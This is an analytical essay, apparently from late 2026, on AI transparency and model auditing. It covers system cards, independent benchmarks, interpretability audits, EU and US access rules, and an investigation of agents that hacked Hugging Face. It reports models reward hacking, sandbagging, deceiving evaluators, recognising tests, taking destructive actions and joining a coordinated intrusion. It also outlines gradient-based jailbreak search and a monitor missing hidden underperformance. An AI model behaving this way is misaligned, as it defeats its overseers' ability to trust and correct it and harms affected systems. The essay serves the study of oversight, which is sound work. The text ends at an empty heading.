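OpenAI's card gives readers at least some of the information they need to interpret its scores, but many companies reveal much less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness about their models and practices. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

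The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 overstates how much less open companies became. The 2025 edition changed the indicators for the first time and made several of them stricter. It also added four companies that scored between 14 and 32, while the other nine averaged about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some of the decline was real. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was very late with the documents for Gemini 2.5.

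Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish the results of capability and risk tests but often don't describe their methods in enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the tests. Only some let third parties assess their models before release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers generally couldn't rule out that a model had been trained on test material.

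The index appeared in December 2025, a few weeks before California's SB 53 took effect, and companies may have become more open since then. But the summaries the law requires could easily leave out the number of attempts, the tools and the reasoning setting.

### What outsiders can check on released models

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can run their own tests. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks covering risks such as prompt injection, help with chemical and biological weapons, and reward hacking (cheating to get a good score without doing the task). The company says it pays for the public tests itself and fully controls what it publishes. Anyone can reuse the results.

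Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI labs and developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia. It says it manages the possible conflicts of interest under a published policy. Nvidia doesn't seem to have received lenient treatment. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, an Nvidia model was the most vulnerable to prompt injection, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 94.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

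The results for reward hacking vary just as widely. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs across 25 scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. This comparison would be hard to make from system cards, because each developer chooses its own tests and settings. OpenAI warns that even scores from its own earlier cards are generally not comparable with those from its latest ones.

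Small differences between the best models can matter too. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan thinks the cheating rate should be very close to zero, because agents get many opportunities to cheat each day. Over 1,000 opportunities, a model with a rate of 0.8 percent would cheat about 8 times, and one with a rate of 4.1 percent about 41 times.

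Public testing gives developers a reason to be careful with their claims, since a competitor, customer or journalist can check those claims against someone else's results. However, tests provide stronger evidence of bad behaviour than of good behaviour. Gemini 3.8 Flash's high rate is strong evidence that it cheats, but GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because it may behave better when it recognises a test. An outside tester without access to the model's internals has little chance of finding out whether it does.

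### Disclosure about models used inside the company

Outsiders can't run any of these tests on a model that a company keeps to itself. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release after internal tests. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, which cites The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive than its predecessors and acted without asking permission. The tests caught this behavior before release, but the public learned about the results from the press.

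Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies what developers should disclose about such models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, try to fill this gap. They focus on models that do privileged work inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models, whether or not customers can also use them. Their proposals fall into four categories:

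- **Capabilities:** how the model is related to public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research and programming, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models it uses.
- **Usage:** what the model works on, how long it runs without human direction, and what proportion of its changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** how the company monitors the model, whether anyone has tried to get the model past the monitors, and how it scores on tests of misalignment and evaluation awareness.
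- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what it will do if the model behaves worryingly.

Capability scores for internal models have the same weaknesses as those for public models, and no outside testing to check them. Charnock and colleagues also admit that the tests they suggest may be approaching saturation, the point at which the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished.

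The figures on usage may be the most valuable part of the proposal, because a model can't lower its apparent risk on this measure by doing badly in a test. If a company reported, for example, that human experts reviewed 90 percent of its model's changes to the training process last year and 40 percent this year, readers would learn that people were checking much less of the model's work, even without knowing how capable it was.

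Current disclosures contain little of this. The GPT-6 Astra card's section on internal use describes encryption, monitoring of all work in which the model uses tools, and an initial period of restricted use. It omits how long Astra works unsupervised and how much of its work people review.

Developers have some good reasons to withhold information. Details about computing could reveal a new model to competitors months before its release, and news of a sudden shift of computing towards internal research could prompt rivals to speed up their own. Describing how monitoring works could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid it. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish only general summaries, delay the release of some facts, and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence. They note that companies already disclose some such information. For example,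 Anthropic has disclosed that its Mythos Preview model made its staff about four times as productive on average.

These safeguards would protect most trade secrets but leave the public with the information that is hardest to check. A company could describe its human review as "extensive" whether it covered 40 percent of changes or 90 percent. Publishing the percentage would reveal very little about how the company trains its models, so commercial secrecy is a weak reason to withhold it.

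## What examining a model's internals adds

Most results in a system card come from giving a model inputs and recording its outputs. An examiner who can also use the weights, activations and gradients can look for things the outputs don't show, such as a hidden ability. Casper and colleagues made the main case for such access in 2024, when there was little direct evidence on how well it worked. Researchers have since tested it by hiding something in a model and seeing who can find it. Access to internals has helped most with bringing out hidden abilities, and much less with explaining a model's behavior.

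### The argument against relying on black-box tests

A model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues note that this approach has proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, someone who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the misbehaviour. This example overstates the problem because good testers don't pick prompts at random, but they still have to think of the right kind of prompt.

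Test results also depend on who wrote the questions. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. A hiring tool can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. Passing a test has become weaker evidence that a model is free of flaws since 2024, because models now often recognise when they are being tested.

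Testing only inputs and outputs is also a weak way to explain a model's answers. An auditor can change one part of an input and see whether the answer changes, but Casper and colleagues say that such comparisons often fail to identify causes. If the auditor asks the model for its reasons, they tend not to match the process that produced the answer. A list of bad outputs also doesn't show a developer how to fix them. Developers usually train the model on the bad examples, which may leave the cause in place.

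Even if all of this is right, it shows only that black-box tests miss things, not that someone with the weights would find them. That would require the white-box methods to work, and Casper and colleagues acknowledged that many of them were imperfect and still under development. Whether they work is the part of the argument that later experiments have tested most directly.

No number of queries can prove that a model will never fail, but the paper also claims, more ambitiously, that a thorough enough understanding of the model's internal computation could supply some of the missing evidence. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers. The logic is sound, but a capable model will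 almost certainly represent something the user has just written, so auditors would rarely get this result. If they did, they would still have to rule out the possibility that the classifier was at fault.

### How each method produces evidence

Gradients let an examiner search for bad inputs instead of guessing them. Suppose an examiner wants to know whether any prompt will get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. The examiner picks a reply that would count as a failure and calculates how changes to each fragment of the prompt would affect the probability of that reply. A fragment of text can't be adjusted slightly, as the colour of a pixel can, so a program uses the gradients to shortlist replacement fragments, tries them, keeps the best and repeats the process many times. The resulting prompt often looks like gibberish, and a human tester would be very unlikely to think of it.

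According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this kind of search on an openly available model and then trying the results on the closed ones. Outsiders can therefore get some of the benefit without white-box access to the model they care about. An examiner with that access can also alter the model's activations directly, rather than its input text. This can expose failures that are hard to reach through prompts, though some of them may be ones that no real prompt would cause.

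Fine-tuning can test for dormant abilities, because a large jump in score after training on a few examples suggests that the model already had the ability. To judge whether a jump is suspiciously large, the examiner also needs to know how much the same training would improve a model whose original score reflected its full ability.

A probe is a formula that reads one property from the activations. At any point in its computation, a model's state is a long list of numbers, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

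score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

To build a probe for dishonesty, an examiner might have the model process statements first as an honest character and then as a dishonest one, and choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best separate the two sets of activations. The probe can then score new answers. But it detects whatever distinguishes the two sets, which could be something other than dishonesty.

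Probes find only what the examiner thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended. They break an activation into a few "features" drawn from a very large set, and another AI model labels each feature. An auditor might notice, for instance, that a feature labelled "criticism of government" is active when the model answers a neutral question.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, which should require informative descriptions. However, a description could contain enough true information to score well and still include false statements.

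Finally, many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can read it without access to internals if the developer is willing to show it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports an experiment with models that researchers had given biases in clinical decisions. An AI auditor with only black-box tools found the bias more often when a model's reasoning openly used it (correlation 0.79). The auditor was best at finding racial bias, followed by gender bias, then age bias.

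A model's written reasoning is very good evidence when the model writes down its real reasons. An auditor can't assume that it does, since a monitor reading GPT-6 Astra's reasoning missed most of the underperformance that OpenAI had told the model to hide.

### Searching for something planted

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) popularised the auditing game, in which researchers train a model to have a secret and auditors try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in that game discovered the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. Anthropic later explained that the successful interpretability tools in its earlier experiments worked by leading auditors back to the training data that had planted the objective. Much of the benefit therefore came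 from combining access to internals with outside-the-box access.

In 2026 Anthropic repeated the game with an AI auditor that couldn't see the training data. The target model put chocolate in every recipe, asked for tips and had dozens of other odd habits. The auditor had to find the one motivation behind them all. It succeeded in only 12 to 15 percent of attempts with natural language autoencoders, compared with less than 3 percent without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

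*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which ones were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Two of the models were sandbagging. Cedar imitated a much smaller model unless the prompt contained a password, and Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The red team also gave two of the three models that weren't sandbagging strange habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

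The blue team had the weights from the start. In the first phase, which allowed 160 person-hours, it could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but it couldn't train the models or use gradients. It classified one model in five correctly. It suspected all three honest models and was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". One of those three was a copy, with extra layers that did nothing, of the small model the team was using as a trusted reference.

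The probes had correctly pointed to Cedar, with high dishonesty scores on many tasks. But they also gave high scores to harmless double negatives in other models. The blue team therefore had no good way to tell that the evidence from its access was right, and didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

In the second phase, the team got 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune. Training Cedar on a single correct answer from a test raised its scores so much that the team caught it. The team also became less suspicious of one honest model but lost confidence in its correct suspicion of Oak, so it finished with two out of five. The team had run out of time to train on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on one example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

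This is the best experimental support so far for the claim that black-box tests are insufficient, but the method that succeeded was very specific. Training the models to stop refusing requests brought out none of the hidden ability. Training on one task and testing on another exposed Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but wouldn't have worked on Oak. A correct answer to the same kind of question as in the test worked every time. For a test about biological weapons, someone would have to supply such an answer, and the examiners would have to handle it safely.

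Honest models sometimes improved too, one of them by 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so a higher score doesn't prove sandbagging. This matters less if the aim is to find out what a model can do, because the examiner has the higher score either way. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model with a planted password may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags without having been trained to. They add that ten models, two games and one blue team are too few to give reliable success rates.

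### Where good questions beat internals

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead of human teams and tested far more models. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained them not to confess. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An examination counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

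| Tools added to ordinary chat | Uses internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with automated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with automated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with automated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the model's internals. One of the hidden behaviours was to give Anthropic's researchers only praise, and no white-box tool helped the investigator find it. But when the investigator used automated prompts to have the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts in the versions of the model that had milder training against confessing.

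White-box tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on models with stronger training against confession. The drop was partly due to false admissions. Models that the investigator steered towards honesty often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, and it wasted time following this up. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same tools.

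The result supports ordinary outside testing less than it seems to. The winning tools didn't need the model's weights, but they did need to force the first words of its reply or remove the chat format, which a customer using a chatbot usually can't do. They also relied on another AI model to write many varied prompts, and without it the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In the hardest group of models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

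In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what a model's internals add from what an auditor could learn by asking the model. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, for example "yes if oversight is low, logging is off and risk is above 70". A third of the models explained their rule truthfully, a third had no training in explaining it, and a third confidently gave a false rule. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one extra tool, and had to predict others.

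They also proved a limit on how much any tool can help:

greatest possible gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2)

Here *I* is the information the tool's output adds about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from past decisions, the model's explanation and the new input. It is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If *I* is 0.005, the gain can't exceed √0.0025, or 5 percentage points, however skilled the auditor is. If the model's explanation already reveals the whole rule, *I* is zero and examining the internals adds nothing.

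In the experiments, when models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as every white-box tool. When explanations were missing or false, gradient-based tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and a method for tracing computations gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradients track which facts affect the decision, while the other tools mostly show which facts are in the input. The experiments used very simple rules in a small model, so real audits are likely to be harder.

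The experiments support the 2024 argument's claim that black-box tests miss important things, as well as its case for fine-tuning. They do not support the expectation that interpretability tools would reliably find what those tests miss, at least with the tools available so far.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted secrets may be unusually easy to read from a model's internals, because the training that plants them is so narrow. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead studied unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a small program for picking random numbers. When an AI investigator renamed the program's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working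 through the arithmetic.

The method required only black-box access, and a full investigation typically cost one or two dollars. Its results weaken the premise that changing inputs is a poor way to find causes. The method seems to work when the investigator tries several changes and repeats each one many times. However, Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects as reliable, because the written explanations may be partly wrong.

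They then tested whether interpretability tools help predict such effects. An AI agent saw a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and judged whether the change would alter the behaviour. Some agents could also use sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or "activation oracles", which are models that answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved the predictions in tests with two target models and agents from three companies. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier games with planted behaviour.

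The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. For changes that altered the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6 percent of cases. An auditor who reads that a model is "thinking about parameter names" still has to work out whether that led to the mistake.

But the agents could only read activations. An auditor with full white-box access could also suppress an activation and see whether the error disappears. Karvonen and colleagues excluded this because it would have come too close to running the experiment the agents had to predict. The study therefore shows a limit of reading internals, but it did not test how much an auditor could learn by changing them.

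### When black-box access is enough

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, and that this is enough to answer some questions. An auditor can learn how a particular model behaves by querying it, but not from its training data or its code, because each can lead to many different models. Black-box access also lets an auditor reuse the same test after a developer changes the design and try situations that haven't happened yet, without seeing trade secrets.

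Cen and Alur add that human recruiters can act differently for an auditor, whereas the results of querying an AI system are "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in practice. This was reasonable for a simple scoring tool in 2024, but it doesn't hold for a model that recognises when it is being tested. They themselves list manipulation of audits as an open problem.

Their most useful idea is to treat an audit as a hypothesis test, so that an auditor can work out what evidence is needed to answer a question. Suppose a law allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points between the rates at which a hiring tool selects men and women. An auditor submits 500 CVs for each group, and the tool selects 30 percent of the men and 22 percent of the women (the figures are invented). The gap of 8 points is 3 over the limit, but its standard error is about 2.8 points. The excess is therefore about 1.1 standard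 errors, less than the 1.6 or so that a standard one-sided test at the 5 percent level requires.

The auditor hasn't proved a violation and the company hasn't proved compliance, so the outcome depends on which the law presumes. Cen and Alur point out that the presumption also affects who has a reason to provide evidence, since a company that benefits from it gains nothing by disclosing more. With 5,000 CVs for each group and the same selection rates, the excess would be about 3.4 standard errors, enough for the auditor to prove a violation. The auditor could get this evidence by running more queries, and access to the model's weights wouldn't help.

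The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly address different questions. Samples are good at estimating averages, such as the selection rate for a known group of applicants, but they can easily miss the worst case over all possible inputs, which determines whether a model will ever help someone build a weapon. Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more than black-box access, for example to check whether a model has really "unlearned" something. They also say queries can't reveal what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice.

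### What the weights can't tell anyone yet

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. They want outside evaluators to have deeper access, partly because even developers have limited insight into how their models work. Developers' limited insight is a good reason for more people to study the models, but it should also lower expectations of what they will find. A developer has the weights, the training records and the staff who built the model. If the developer can't explain a model's decision, a regulator with the same weights probably can't either.

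Anthropic recently reported signs in Claude's activations that the model suspected it was being tested, which someone reading only its outputs would have missed almost entirely. These signs appeared 16 percent of the time in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, though Claude never said it suspected a test. The figure was 26 percent on a well-known coding benchmark and less than 1 percent in a sample of real conversations.

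The same tool sometimes produces false statements. One was that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it didn't. A reader can catch that kind of error by checking the text, but has nothing comparable to check when a false statement is about the model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes rather than relying on single statements, and tries to confirm them with other methods. The tool also takes too much computation to run on every part of a long transcript.

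In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals indicates that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The analysis helps because the actions might look like honest mistakes from the outputs alone, but it doesn't explain why the model takes them anyway.

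Three months later, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It cited greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. If a developer could tell from a model's internals how it would act in new situations, such incidents should have changed the estimate much less.

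A legal right to a model's weights would therefore be valuable to an auditor, but it wouldn't yet let them fully explain the model's decisions. Suppose a hiring tool marks down applicants with gaps in their employment. With the weights, a regulator could suppress the activations that represent the gap and measure how much the score rises. The regulator could then tell a rejected applicant that the gap probably lowered their score by two points on a ten-point scale, but couldn't yet fully explain how the model arrived at a 4.

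## The access that auditors and regulators have now

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand a model's weights. California, New York and Illinois have not given their officials that right, and the US government tests unreleased models only when developers agree. Most outsiders who examine a leading model still need the company's invitation, so the company largely decides what they see and how long they have.

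| Who looks | At what | When | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, or experts it appoints | Potentially anything the company's staff can reach, including weights | When documents aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risk | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice | Whatever access is "appropriate" | Mainly before release | They have no power of their own |
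| Auditors in Illinois | Materials needed to judge compliance | Every year from 2028 | State fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Officials in California and New York | Risk summaries and incident reports | Every three months, and after incidents | Fines, but no right to inspect the model |
| US federal testers | Unreleased models, often with safeguards removed | Before release, and sometimes after | Nothing in law |

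### What the European Commission can demand

*Article 92* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model in two situations. The office can check whether a provider is complying with the act, but only if the information it has already requested isn't enough. It can also investigate a model that poses systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert from the act's scientific panel of independent experts. That wording doesn't require an alert, so a leak or a news story could presumably prompt an investigation. In both situations, the office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

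The article is vague about access. It mentions APIs (the interfaces through which software sends queries to a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company could have read this as black-box access plus some code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, makes that reading much harder to defend.

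Article 2 of the regulation lets the Commission request the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the "system state" while using the model. The system state probably includes activations, so examiners could suppress activations linked to recognising a test and see whether the model behaves worse. With the weights they could also fine-tune the model, though the regulation doesn't mention fine-tuning. Access to the hosting infrastructure could show whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter. The Commission can also request broader access, such as "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The regulation doesn't name training data, which the Commission would probably have to seek through its separate power to request information.

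The company also can't impose technical or other limits that would seriously impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds for the access. Slow access can make some tests impossible. At ten questions a minute, for example, a test with 100,000 questions takes about a week.

The Commission can have the company switch off logging that would track what the examiners do. Otherwise the company could train its next model on the examiners' questions, perhaps by accident if logged conversations end up in the training data. But logs also help a company notice someone stealing its weights, which may be why the regulation lets the Commission have logging switched off only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

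The Commission can ask only for access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, so a check on whether a provider published a summary of its training content wouldn't justify a request for the weights. A company could also resist by arguing in court that the regulation goes beyond what Article 92 allows. Even if that argument failed, it might delay an evaluation by months.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this if it finds on first examination that a provider has broken the act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. None of the three state laws gives officials a similar power.

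There is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 92. The power is only four months old, and the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests access, so even a quick investigation would probably begin with meetings and paperwork. But neither the article nor the regulation requires the Commission to announce a request, so it could have made one without the public knowing.

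Companies that sign the Code of Practice also agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. This commitment is much weaker, because the company appoints the evaluators and makes the first judgement about what access is appropriate. One company might give evaluators a month with a helpful-only model and its written reasoning, while another might give them five days with the version it plans to sell. An evaluator who thinks five days is too short can complain or decline the work, but can't fine the company. The Commission could later decide that the company had not complied with the code, but the model would probably be on sale by then.

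### Illinois's audit and New York's missing one

From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly audit of developers' compliance, not of safety as such. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the act, which requires developers to publish and follow a framework, issue transparency reports, send the state summaries of internal risks and avoid false statements. The auditor must also describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority.

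Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model's ability to help with biological weapons and to hold back any model that scores above 60 percent. The auditor finds that the company ran the test, the model scored 45 percent, and the right executive approved the release. The company has kept its promise even if the test was so easy to misread that the score means very little. Still, no framework contains outside evidence that staff followed it, and the audit would supply that.

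The audit doesn't directly cover the duty to report safety incidents, because that duty is in a different section of the act. A developer that failed to report an incident could in principle pass, unless the failure also broke a promise in its framework. But every framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents, so a careful auditor would probably look at them.

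The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The act doesn't say whether the auditor can run the model. If a developer offered only its test records, the auditor would have no obvious way to insist on more. But the published report must describe the audit's methods and the kinds of information reviewed, so readers would at least learn that the auditor hadn't tested the model.

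Under the statute, the state doesn't automatically receive the auditor's full report, though commentators disagree about this. The developer must send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both can also get access "upon request", but again "with redactions". The disagreement probably comes from a passage on public records, which exempts from disclosure any unredacted report "in the possession of" either office. That passage would protect a full copy if the state got one, perhaps voluntarily from the developer or by court order, but it doesn't entitle the state to one. The developer has to keep the full report for as long as it offers the model and for five years afterwards, so the Attorney General could presumably seek it in a lawsuit.

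New York's AI safety law does not require audits. The bill as introduced would have made large developers hire auditors and send yearly reports to the Attorney General, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The 2026 amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the whole article signed into law in 2025, removing any audit requirement left in it. For outside assessment, developers now only have to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and summarise how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model, which they could do by reporting that none took part.

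California's SB 53 doesn't require audits either, although the governor's own expert group had recommended third-party assessment. Illinois could eventually accept a federal substitute for its audit, only if the federal rules required independent audits at least as strict.

### Testing by the US government

No federal law requires AI developers to let the government test their models, but the largest American developers all do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does the testing. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with it since 2024, renegotiated theirs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

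By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which makes the results easier to interpret because a model that fails a task is less likely to have refused it. CAISI's announcement doesn't mention weights or activations, so the centre may have had only black-box access to these less guarded models. CAISI also had no permanent legal standing when it signed the agreements, and its access depended on the companies' consent.

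Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opened a second federal route on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners.

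Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would also fit the order's description. The benchmarking covers only hacking, which leaves biological and chemical weapons to CAISI's evaluations. The order also says it doesn't authorise any mandatory licensing or approval before release.

Beyond that, outsiders know little about how the arrangement works. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covers and who may read it. He also asked whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK's AISI could lose early access to American models.

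The arrangement may also be less voluntary than the order suggests, and the title of Conner's article calls it a "de facto" licensing system. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes how an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days that summer, and how OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected users for its first two weeks. De Mooy thinks developers probably calculate that resisting would hurt them more than complying. This seems likely, since a company that has just seen a competitor lose its main products for almost three weeks has a strong reason to accept a 30-day test. But this pressure gives the government access without establishing a clear rule, so developers can't predict what officials will ask to see and outsiders can't tell whether officials saw enough.

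De Mooy accepts that the tests themselves may need to be secret. She compares them with export controls on encryption, where the government published the strength of encryption that triggered the rules but kept its assessment methods classified. The public learns very little from federal testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. De Mooy cites reports that, days after the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

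### How long private evaluators get

Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have no legal right to see a model before its release. Outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Few figures for 2026 are public, but evaluators still had little time in at least some cases. Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra were so brief that Apollo's conclusions were weaker, and METR's investigation at OpenAI that summer was originally planned to last two days.

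The first phase of AISI's sandbagging game took about 160 hours, as much time as four people work in a week. The team misjudged most of the models in that phase despite having their weights. Evaluators with only black-box access would have less information about the models in the same time.

Evaluators can sometimes get information instead of deeper access to the model. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR gave the company an "assurance checklist" of questions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model weren't misleading. OpenAI also let METR use AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. METR could examine this reasoning itself, but for the checklist it had to rely more on OpenAI's honesty and knowledge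 of its own model.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face led to much deeper voluntary access. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the agents had behaved. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account.

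METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains the terms of the investigation. OpenAI set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. OpenAI added one of the seven, about whether the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators could question staff, and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, which OpenAI provided several times.

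On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, the records of what each agent did and thought. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The sample was useful for studying how the attack worked, but not for estimating how many agents chose not to take part, because it mostly left those agents out. After METR raised the problem, OpenAI invited the team back for a third visit and supplied 1,196 transcripts, this time selected by whether the agent had interacted with the message board the agents were using. METR could then report that over 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack.

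Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days without AI. METR says they often ran to many millions of tokens. Even at two million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would come to about 2 billion words, which would take one person roughly 65 years to read full-time. The investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute so they could finish.

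### What the investigation established

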